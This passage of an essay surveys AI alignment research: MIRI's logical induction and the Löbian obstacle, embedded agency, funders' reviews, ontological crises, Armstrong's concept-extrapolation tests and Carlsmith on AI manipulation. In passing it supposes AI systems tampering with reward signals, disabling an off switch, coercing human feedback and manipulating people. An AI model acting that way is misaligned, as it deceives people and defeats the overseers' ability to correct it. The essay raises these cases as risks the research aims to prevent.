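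The last reason is an argument against relying on the capacity-first approach. People who understand probability theory can ask a machine for faster ways to approximate it. Without that understanding, they would have to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have trouble telling whether the machine had answered the right question. Dai hoped that a reasoner with roughly the right idea of philosophy would correct its own mistakes, whereas Soares and Fallenstein wanted people to understand at least the central tasks before handing them to a machine.

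### Prices on mathematical statements

The program's best-known result is a theory of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) notes that it wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory theory. People had instead collected properties that a good reasoner should have. A reasoner with no quick way to calculate a distant digit of pi should assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7. If it knows that two statements can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before it can prove or disprove either. It also shouldn't be certain of anything without a proof.

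MIRI's researchers first achieved two of these aims with separate methods. One respected logical relations between statements, and the other learned from how often similar statements had turned out to be true. According to Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, the obvious way to achieve either aim ruled out the other. Soares thought noticing this conflict was a more impressive step than proving the theorems in the two papers.

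The solution that followed treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each day, the reasoner posts prices at which it must buy or sell shares. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly derives consequences from some axioms and publishes what it has proved so far.

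A trader is a program that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A gain or loss counts as possible if the published proofs haven't yet ruled it out. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The reasoner satisfies the **logical induction criterion** if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

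The limit on traders makes the criterion achievable. Under the usual Dutch book standard, anyone who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can take its money, so only a reasoner that knew all of mathematics would be safe. The weaker standard requires the reasoner to learn only the patterns that a reasonably fast program could find.

Suppose the reasoner always charges 30 cents for a share in "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7". A trader can sell one share for each digit, collecting 30 cents every time and paying out $1 about one time in ten. The trader makes an average of 20 cents a share and can limit its possible losses by starting with small stakes. If the price were always 5 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

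Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm and proved that the prices it sets are safe from every efficient trader at once. The algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines their orders as if they worked for one firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist because a trader's orders have to change gradually as prices change. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any price from 50 cents up would trade at every price, but one that changes gradually from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

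### What follows from the criterion

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve desirable properties of a reasoner. They designed their theory to secure only two, from which the other ten follow: a computer can calculate the reasoner's probabilities, and efficient traders can't exploit them.

The simplest argument shows that the reasoner's confidence in each statement, expressed as a price, must approach a limit. If the price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time.

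The reasoner also learns to recognise theorems before it sees their proofs. Let P*ₙ*(φ) be the price of the statement φ on day *n*, and suppose an efficient program generates a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … Then P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the theorem prover takes far longer than *n* days to prove φ*ₙ*. If the price were 90 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, wait for the proofs, and gain at least 10 cents a share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the next ones.

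Turing's proof that no machine can always tell what another will do still applies to the reasoner. But if an efficient program lists machines that all eventually stop, the reasoner comes to expect each new machine on the list to stop. If the listed machines never stop, it learns not to expect them to stop within any time limit a computer could calculate.

Even statements about the reasoner's own beliefs don't lead to contradictions. A friend with a perfect brain scanner might tell you, "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, it will be false, and if you become confident that it is false, it will be true. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such claims approach 80 cents, and the remaining differences are too small for an efficient trader to exploit.

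These results are impressive for so short a definition, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions deserve more thought. Most of the guarantees concern the long run, and the known bounds on how soon the prices become accurate are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a logical inductor has good beliefs about logical counterfactuals, which UDT requires.

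Because the guarantees are long-run, changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days doesn't stop it from satisfying the criterion. A reasoner could therefore give absurd answers for a billion days and still count as a logical inductor, and no amount of watching a real system could prove that it fails the criterion.

### The Löbian obstacle

Vingean reflection includes the question of whether an AI can trust a successor it builds. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The AI would like to reason that any action the successor takes will be safe, because the successor will have proved it safe. This reasoning requires the premise that whatever the axioms prove is true.

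Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, limits this approach. By the theorem, an AI that could prove its premise for every statement, including "0 = 1", could also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent AI can't establish in this way that a successor with the same axioms is trustworthy. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the last, which is a poor basis for self-improvement. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

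Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar found a partial way round it. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* describes how they implemented the missing principle in theorem-proving software by assuming that a certain very large kind of infinite set exists. Stronger axioms can thus be used to justify trusting weaker ones, but not to justify trusting themselves.

Logical induction offers a different kind of trust. Instead of proving that its conclusions are true, a reasoner can expect its later beliefs to be reliable:

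P(φ, judged now | P(φ, judged later) > *p*) ≥ *p*, approximately.

If a reasoner learns that it will later think φ more than 70% likely, it should now think φ at least about 70% likely. Garrabrant and colleagues had to qualify this rule for statements like the friend's, because a reasoner that knows its future probability exactly can do better on such a statement than its future self. They proved a version in which the reasoner has only slightly imprecise information about its later beliefs. This is progress on self-trust, but an AI that trusts its own future beliefs about mathematics may still be unable to judge a more intelligent successor's plans.

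### Agents inside their own world

*Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why so many of these problems arise together. It compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees through a screen and controls with buttons. He can hold every possible game in his mind, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

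Researchers already have a good theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every environment a computer program could produce. A program of *ℓ* bits gets a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, so adding ten bits cuts its weight about a thousandfold. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, and AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei.

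They divided the task into four parts. Decision theory has to explain how Emmy can compare actions when the one she will take is another fact about the world. A theory of embedded world-models has to explain how she can learn when the world is too big to fit in her head. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of hypotheses and eliminates the wrong ones, but Emmy can't store even one complete, correct hypothesis. The work on embedded world-models also includes anthropics, logical uncertainty and ontological crises.

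Robust delegation concerns agents that build or become more intelligent agents, and includes the Löbian obstacle. Emmy decides what her successor will be like, but it may understand her far better than she understands it. The last part, subsystem alignment, concerns conflicts inside a single agent. If Emmy creates a subsystem to make money so that she can save the world, it might propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. She could also create such a subsystem by accident while searching for a solution to another problem.

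Demski and Garrabrant stress that these are parts of one problem and that the features causing them are connected. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of ordinary parts, and a world much larger than she is might contain copies of her. The framework gives a clearer account of what is missing than a list of puzzles does, but it appeared in 2019, some five years after the technical agenda, and is still mainly a survey of obstacles. In 2016, MIRI had described a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020", meaning a comparable theory for agents like Emmy, as a very ambitious target, and it did not reach that target.

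### Competence as a formal property

One outside commentator, who had not discussed the matter with MIRI, thought its researchers were trying to specify philosophical competence formally. The commentator doubted that they meant to build an AI with a decision theory module, a logical induction module and so on, because such a design would fail. Logicians made it possible to ask new questions about mathematics by defining proof precisely. A precise definition of good reasoning might do the same for metaphilosophy, and designers could try to prove that a system meets the definition even if it contains neural networks that nobody can interpret.

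The commentator's main example is logical induction. Its criterion, that no trader can exploit a reasoner's prices forever, is the important part, and the algorithm matters because it shows that the criterion can be satisfied. A reasoner never escapes some mistake if and only if its prices contain a pattern that a trader could exploit forever. The commentator therefore regards the criterion as an exact definition of never being stuck in error.

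This would be part of the explicit method that Dai's white-box approach requires. But the definition covers only errors that an efficient trader could exploit, and it relies on a theorem prover to settle the bets. A theorem prover could settle a bet on "chickens' interests count for a great deal" only if a designer added axioms about ethics, and choosing those axioms is the philosophical problem. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, the criterion requires only that its price converge to a value strictly between $0 and $1, so two reasoners could both satisfy the criterion and disagree forever.

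The definition is also about permanent error, while philosophers usually worry about long-lasting mistakes. Someone who holds a false moral view for fifty years and then gives it up hasn't made a permanent error, but may have done a great deal of harm. Logical induction therefore describes one kind of competence, in a field where proofs eventually establish who was right. Garrabrant and colleagues say only that it captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts.

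### The reviews

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on risks from AI, reviewed five of MIRI's recent papers and results. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

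Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its assessment. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years.

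The comparison with a graduate student is a poor measure of the whole program. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and no outside academic reviewed logical induction, because MIRI hadn't yet published it. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. This may have been right, but if 100 hours of study by a sympathetic expert isn't enough to recognise progress, it is hard to say how a funder could detect a lack of it.

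A year later, a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding reviewed logical induction very favourably. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. One critic had bet $1,000 in the comments on a MIRI fundraising post that the next review would not rate the research more highly, and lost. Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million in February 2019 and a further $7.7 million in 2020. The four grants total about $14.6 million, but they supported MIRI as a whole, and by then agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main project.

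Dewey explained his own doubts in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI and CDT were unsatisfactory, and that basic science often pays off in unpredictable ways. But he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix its faults. He also thought a good theory of AI should have attracted more AI researchers. MIRI's unusual style and distance from universities couldn't fully explain their lack of interest, because they had shown more interest in other topics MIRI proposed, such as how to make an AI accept correction.

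Dewey estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research, and 10% once he took the alternatives into account. The alternative he favoured was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This is close to Dai's black-box approach, and it too frees researchers from having to find and solve every important problem in advance. Its weakness is that it depends on human judgement, which is least reliable on the questions that people find most confusing.

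Soares replied that designers can make small early mistakes that are very hard to correct later. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares also argued that machine-learning researchers use probability theory as a guide even when they don't follow it exactly, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. Dewey doubted that the program would make AI safer, but he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy. He based this view mostly on conversations with a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously.

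### MIRI changes course

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new, more engineering-heavy research, most of which it kept private. This project sought a practical basis for AI that didn't depend on today's machine-learning methods. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that the project had "largely failed", meaning that Soares and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. That judgment was about the newer project, though people sometimes read it as a verdict on agent foundations. Soares wasn't sure whether the project failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

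Work on agent foundations continued alongside it. Demski built on logical induction in essays on how a reasoner may change its mind, which led to a research agenda on how machines could learn norms. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false, as Emmy's must be. It appears to apply to decision theory, anthropics and combining probability with logic. In both cases, work on one problem provided tools for others but did not produce the general theory that MIRI had wanted.

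In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought technical researchers were very unlikely to make AI safe in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The agent foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results soon enough. It praised the team's work, and had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding.

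One reader found the decision puzzling, since the point of a halt would be to gain time for this kind of research. Someone defending MIRI replied that it still supported some other AI alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. Another participant was helping the former team find an organisation to handle its money. The researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and the most likely arrangement was an umbrella organisation for people pursuing separate projects.

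Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no new funding yet. He nevertheless returned to research, and *Understanding Trust* followed in 2025. It takes up one of the program's old questions, when an agent should approve of a changed version of itself. People who never belonged to the program also continue to work on its problems. DiGiovanni's 2026 essay on doing decision theory backwards, for example, is about what should count as evidence for a decision theory. The technical agenda mostly took the answer to that question for granted.

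### Why it ended this way

MIRI (2024) says it changed strategy because research there and elsewhere had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". That judgment depends on the expected deadline, which had moved closer. In 2016 Soares thought AI smarter than people might be 15 or 150 years away. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers gave estimates, with a median of 9 years. A program that seemed worthwhile under the first forecast could seem hopeless under the second, even if no one had learned that its methods were bad. Past cases don't show how long the work should have taken, either. Turing answered Hilbert's question after eight years, but Pascal and Fermat solved the problem of points only after it had been open for 160 years.

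A shortage of people probably slowed the work but is unlikely to be the main explanation. In 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million, and hoped to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers. By the end of 2019 it had added eight research staff in two years (MIRI 2019). From 2019 to 2023 it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, but chose to spend most of this money on other projects. In 2021 and 2022 it kept the agent foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it. The team was therefore small partly because MIRI's confidence was declining. A small team could also produce results, since logical induction had needed only five authors.

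Deep learning did more damage to the program's practical purpose. MIRI had hoped to influence the design of the first generally intelligent systems while designers could still choose among approaches. Companies instead trained large neural networks, whose reasoning follows no explicit decision theory, and the success of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some people at MIRI more pessimistic. Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned in 2016 that the work was unlikely to be useful if AI developed this way. But deep learning hasn't resolved the program's questions. A trained network that can predict copies of itself still has to choose how to act, and its designers may want to know what a good choice would be.

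MIRI's way of selecting problems may also have contributed. Soares and Fallenstein looked for questions that were tractable and neglected, but other researchers may have neglected some of them because they were not tractable, or because nobody could tell what an answer would look like. A commentator who had helped write about how the research might be useful recalled that clearing up basic confusions took much longer than the researchers had expected. It is hard to judge how tractable a question is before finding out what it means.

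That leaves the method of turning philosophical questions into mathematics. The program provides some evidence about this, because similar people used similar methods on logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals over the same years, and only the work on logical uncertainty produced a widely admired result. For logical uncertainty, the researchers had a list of properties that most people wanted, could prove which ones conflicted, and could check a proposed solution against all of them. For logical counterfactuals, people agree about simple cases, such as taking $10 instead of $5, but have no comparable list for the harder ones. One success and one failure don't establish a rule, but they fit the pattern in the older cases, where having a test of success mattered more than having a precise question.

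It is harder to say whether MIRI should have studied philosophical competence directly instead. Dai reports that almost nobody works on metaphilosophy, so there is no program of similar size that took that approach to compare with MIRI's. MIRI's researchers did learn something about method from their work on logical induction. They discovered that two reasonable aims conflicted under the obvious approaches, then found a single standard from which both followed. Another philosopher could try the same thing, but Soares doesn't explain in his account how Garrabrant noticed the conflict or thought of a market, and an engineer trying to build a machine that does philosophy would need to know that.

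## Values when the picture of the world changes

Suppose engineers build an AI to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others, and they give the AI a model of the world in which atoms have no parts. The AI then discovers that atoms do have parts, and later that those parts are disturbances in quantum fields. Its new model predicts experiments far better, but it consists of field values, and nothing in it is labeled "carbon atom". Before the AI can pursue its goal, it has to work out which arrangements of fields count as diamond.

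Most of this is easy, because clusters with six protons behave much as carbon atoms did in the old model. But some of these clusters have six neutrons, while others have eight and slowly turn into nitrogen. The engineers thought all carbon atoms were alike, so their definition doesn't settle whether a crystal of the unstable kind is diamond. This is a mild ontological crisis. The woman who promised to keep her father's soul at peace faces a worse one, because nothing in her new model behaves even roughly like a soul.

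### Translating a goal between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) made the first attempt at a general method. One of its examples is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, but the agent's quantum model may not include atoms. The agent's designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since the range of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. But the signal is only a stand-in for the region the designers care about, and the agent might learn to tamper with the signal.

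De Blanc instead translates the goal. Each model has a finite number of states, with tables that show how likely each state is to follow another after a given action, and what the agent is likely to see in each state. A translation φ gives, for every state *s* of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state *t* of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

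U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) U_old(*t*).

To find φ, the method also looks for a translation ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair that best allows each model to simulate the other. For example, one should be able to predict what happens after a step to the right in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, taking the step there and translating the result back. If T_old and T_new are the tables for that action, this means

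ψ T_old φ ≈ T_new and φ T_new ψ ≈ T_old.

The translated states should also lead the agent to expect the same observations as the original states. A computer adds up the errors in all these comparisons and repeatedly makes small adjustments to φ and ψ to reduce the total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The search gave several different solutions in ten runs from random starting points, and the best was roughly this:

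| New square | Corresponds to old square | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand on the second square, the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the new second square.

But suppose the designers chose the right-hand end because they had put a charger four squares from the left wall. The agent should then stop one square short of the end. De Blanc mentions this answer but doubts that it is plausible. The method could not produce it, because φ depends only on the structure of the two models, not on why the designers chose the goal.

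De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover new sensors, time steps of a different length or quantities that vary continuously. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) makes the more general complaint that people who write about these crises usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious what we would want. The corridor is such an example. For harder cases, De Blanc suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values.

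### Crises in people

Wei Dai took up that suggestion in December 2012 by imagining a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world and its goal are both defined in terms of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The program that evaluates the robot's goal needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes when it receives particles instead.

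Dai argued that people's everyday models are like the robot's. They divide the world into oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and people's values apply to those things. It is easy to be selfish if one object in your model is labeled "self", but a complete list of particles has no such label and no entry for how much pain somebody is in.

People's values survive learning physics because people keep the everyday model and consult physics when it helps. A surgeon can believe that a patient is a collection of particles without deciding which patterns of particles are pain. Dai thinks this is a clever arrangement but doubts it would survive a future in which people have many copies or merge into group minds. Questions about identity already affect some thought experiments, such as Armstrong's coupon example, where the most a selfish buyer should pay depends on whom she regards as herself.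 Kulveit (2025), in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, worries that AI systems will inherit the human concept of self. They don't need to identify with a single running instance, but may do so because people model them on humans.

It is unclear whether anyone has yet come through a severe crisis of this sort. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagreed, because the believer's new model of the world still contains the self, other people and matter, and has lost only one kind of person. A reader objected that someone who derives every duty from God's will would be left with no duties. Dai doubted that anyone's values work like that, since believers often break what they take to be God's commands and so presumably care about other things too.

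Another reader saw no crisis. This reader thought the moral importance of a fetus increases gradually during pregnancy, ate meat, and had no trouble deciding what to do. Dai answered that most people don't have to face the problem yet. That is fair, but it also means there are few human solutions to copy.

There may be no single correct solution. One participant compared values to operations in mathematics. Addition extends from whole numbers to fractions in only one sensible way, but "differentiate *n* times" can be extended in several ways that give different results. For example, if you differentiate a constant half a time, one standard definition gives zero and another doesn't. Dai took seriously the possibility that our everyday models are too haphazard for any principled translation, which might leave people with good reason to be nihilists. But Dai also hoped that one general procedure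 for moving between models might solve many ethical problems at once, which is the capacity-first approach applied to a single family of problems.

### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who also proposed ADT, defined what it means for a value to have no single correct translation. In *Model splintering formalism*, a model consists of some features, such as temperature or colour, the situations it covers, and probabilities that connect the features. Suppose a better model covers more situations, and let *q*(*e*) be the old model's description of a situation *e*. A new reward function R* agrees with the old one, R, if

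R*(*e*) = R(*q*(*e*))

for every situation that the old model could describe. Many functions meet this condition, because it allows any value at all in situations the old model didn't cover. Armstrong therefore also asks for an extension that is simple or natural. If there is exactly one, the goal carries over. If there are none or several, the goal "splinters". De Blanc's search always produces an answer, whereas this definition picks out the cases in which an agent shouldn't rely on any one answer.

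AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of mass. In Newton's physics, an object's mass equals its momentum divided by its velocity and doesn't depend on its speed. In special relativity, no quantity has both properties. At 60% of the speed of light, momentum divided by velocity is 1.25 times the quantity that stays fixed. An agent told to keep a spacecraft's mass constant would need to know which of the two quantities its designers cared about, but designers who assumed Newton's physics would have had no reason to specify.

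A machine's values can become ambiguous even when its understanding of physics stays the same. It might learn to recognise happiness from photographs of smiling people, then find that it can make people smile without making them happy. Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation, in which the machine looks for the different interpretations that fit its training. It can then ask a person which is right, act in a way that satisfies all of them, or choose one. His company, Aligned AI, has tested parts of this proposal.

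### Tests with pictures and a game

The company's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced HappyFaces, a set of images that each show a face with a word printed across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD", so the labels don't show whether the task is to recognise expressions or to read words. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for words, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows.

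The test images contain equal numbers of each combination. A program that learned only to read, and gave the same answers for faces, would be right about every word and half the faces, for an average of 75%, so only higher scores are interesting. The task gets harder as the "mix rate", the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict, falls. Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0 to 30%. Once an algorithm has both classifiers, a person can settle what the task was by labelling one conflicting image.

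A reader thought the contest posed an ordinary clustering problem, solved by sorting the pictures into four groups and building both classifiers from those groups. Another participant asked how to stop contestants from cropping the images to separate the words from the faces. The answer was to ask them not to, because cropping would rely on their own knowledge of which features matter. In philosophy, nobody supplies that knowledge, and finding the relevant features is often most of the work.

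Aligned AI's other test used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. In the new levels it can be anywhere, and the agent gets no further information about rewards. An ordinary agent keeps running right and collects the coin only if it is in the way. The company's algorithm explored the new levels and found both possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent then pursued both. Another showed a person two images, each of a situation valuable under one of the goals, and asked which was better.

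Armstrong compared the agents' success rates with that of a simple agent that moves or jumps to the right at random. The ordinary agent did slightly better than the random one. The agent that pursued both goals beat the random agent by about twice the ordinary agent's margin, and the one that asked beat it by more than four times that margin. These are also the company's own figures.

One commenter objected that any AI capable of science would notice that two hypotheses fit its experience and do an experiment to decide between them. But the new levels give no rewards, so the agent couldn't learn which goal its designers intended by trying both, and would still have to ask them.

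*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the algorithm, ACE, works. Two classifiers learn to give the correct answers for all the labelled examples. Suppose there are also 1,000 unlabelled images, and the researchers assume that the two concepts conflict in at least 10% of them. ACE picks the 50 images most likely to get a "no" from the first classifier and a "yes" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the opposite answers. It then trains the classifiers to give those conflicting answers more confidently. Repeating this turns small accidental differences between the classifiers into two distinct concepts.

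The results depend on the assumed mix rate of 10%. Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with two similar methods, DivDis and D-BAT, on six sets of images and texts, at true mix rates from 10% to 100%. With the assumed rate set at 10%, ACE beat the others when the true rate was 10% but became less accurate as the true rate rose. With the assumed rate set at 50%, ACE was the best method at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower ones. The researchers also offer a way to estimate the rate without labels. They scored the methods by using the correct answers to decide which classifier stood for which concept, so the experiment measures whether ACE finds both concepts, not whether it identifies the one people meant.

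ACE also favours boundaries that run through gaps between examples, and Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts have their boundaries in such gaps too. This is reasonable for faces and printed words, but less so for many of the concepts philosophers argue about. For instance, a fetus develops continuously into a baby, so there is no gap in which to put the start of its moral importance.

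### Generalising values

In 2026 Armstrong began looking for colleagues and money for a larger program on what he now calls value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have seen before. An AI would first learn to recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters to its values, then to work out which values and concepts are relevant, and eventually to extend them with less and less human help. Armstrong said that training models on transcripts of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems would help but wasn't the plan, because people don't usually notice that a case is unusual by reasoning in words.

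He illustrated this with the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Armstrong told the language model Claude 5 Fable a version in which a scientist gave a similar definition, and a listener grabbed "one of his fellows" by the neck and argued that this fellow was too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude defended the fellow's humanity. It recognised the resemblance to the old story and suggested using a plucked bird to refute the definition, but it didn't consider that the fellow might be one. Armstrong concluded that language models discuss concepts well but don't check whether a description suits the situation. A single misleading prompt is weak evidence for this. Most people would take "fellow" to mean a person, and a reader pointed out that anyone in the room would have seen the chicken.

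Armstrong's stronger argument is that other approaches to alignment implicitly depend on value generalisation. Many of them rely on honest human feedback about what an AI does. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, the first of two posts in which he makes the argument, he asks what it would mean for this feedback to be "uncoerced". An AI that threatens someone with a gun is clearly coercing them. But if a child is in danger and there is no time to explain, we would want the AI to tell the parent, "Do this or your child dies." We wouldn't want the AI to have created the danger, or to have let the danger develop in order to get its way. Each clarification of "uncoerced" brings in more of our other values.

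The same happens with off switches. Researchers, including Armstrong, have designed AIs that are indifferent to whether someone switches them off in one particular way. Such an AI won't try to stop anyone from switching it off that way, but it might melt down the switch to make a commemorative coin. To avoid doing so, it would need to understand what the switch is for. Armstrong concludes that alignment can't be divided into simpler problems that people solve separately, unless the AI can generalise. If he is right, this counts against a problem-first approach meant to assemble a safe AI from separate solutions, because the concepts in each solution could splinter.

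In the second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) explains why values are harder to extend than scientific concepts. Biologists could give up the idea of a vital force when it stopped being useful, but an AI whose job is to prevent suffering mustn't give up the concept of suffering just because its physics works without it. Experiments also can't show that a value has gone wrong, as they can for a scientific concept. Armstrong admits that treating all these difficulties as one problem is a judgement call. He says the way to find out is to try, and see whether the project succeeds or breaks up into unrelated problems.

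A reader asked how anyone could verify that an AI's moral goals had been met. Armstrong replied that, with a good theory of generalisation, people could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. But whoever judges the test has to know which extensions are good, and people disagree about that in the cases that matter most.

### Philosophy as extending concepts

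In January 2026 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, argued that much of what philosophers do is extend concepts to new cases. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares our judgements about familiar cases to an AI's training data. A philosopher who tests a definition of knowledge on Gettier's cases is extending a concept beyond the familiar cases. People searching for reflective equilibrium may also revise the judgements they started with. For example, someone who always thought it was fine to eat meat may decide that this doesn't fit their other beliefs about animals.

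Carlsmith doubts that every concept has one correct extension. People with different values may disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and so may people who start from the same values and develop them differently. We may still want an AI to develop them in our way, even if we can't say exactly what our way is. This is why Carlsmith writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy, and treats the question "like which humans?" as part of the wider question of whom an AI should serve.

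Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation and giving someone a relevant fact usually isn't, but it is hard to say which kinds of emotional appeal are. People manage with this vague concept partly because nobody can predict precisely how another person will react. A highly capable AI could predict and influence people far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers. If it knows how you will respond to every wording, then whatever wording it chooses will lead you to a conclusion it foresaw. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophe for humanity if AIs ended up systematically manipulating people, so the AIs would have to extend the concept well to cases like these.

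The AI can't always ask, because the situation may be too complicated for a person to understand or there may not be enough time. Worse, the AI may foresee that people will call its behaviour acceptable if it describes the situation one way and manipulative if it describes it another way. It then has to decide which description is fair before it can ask, and that is also a question about manipulation. Armstrong's one-question solution works in CoinRun because showing someone two pictures doesn't change which goal they had in mind.

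Many hard cases matter less than manipulation. If you value life and come across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, there may be no answer to whether it is alive. Whatever makes the case doubtful probably also makes the pattern less valuable to you than a dog. Carlsmith therefore doesn't think people must settle every such question in advance. But manipulation is urgent, because while researchers work on the other questions, they will be relying on AIs that could manipulate them.

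### A small model of philosophy?

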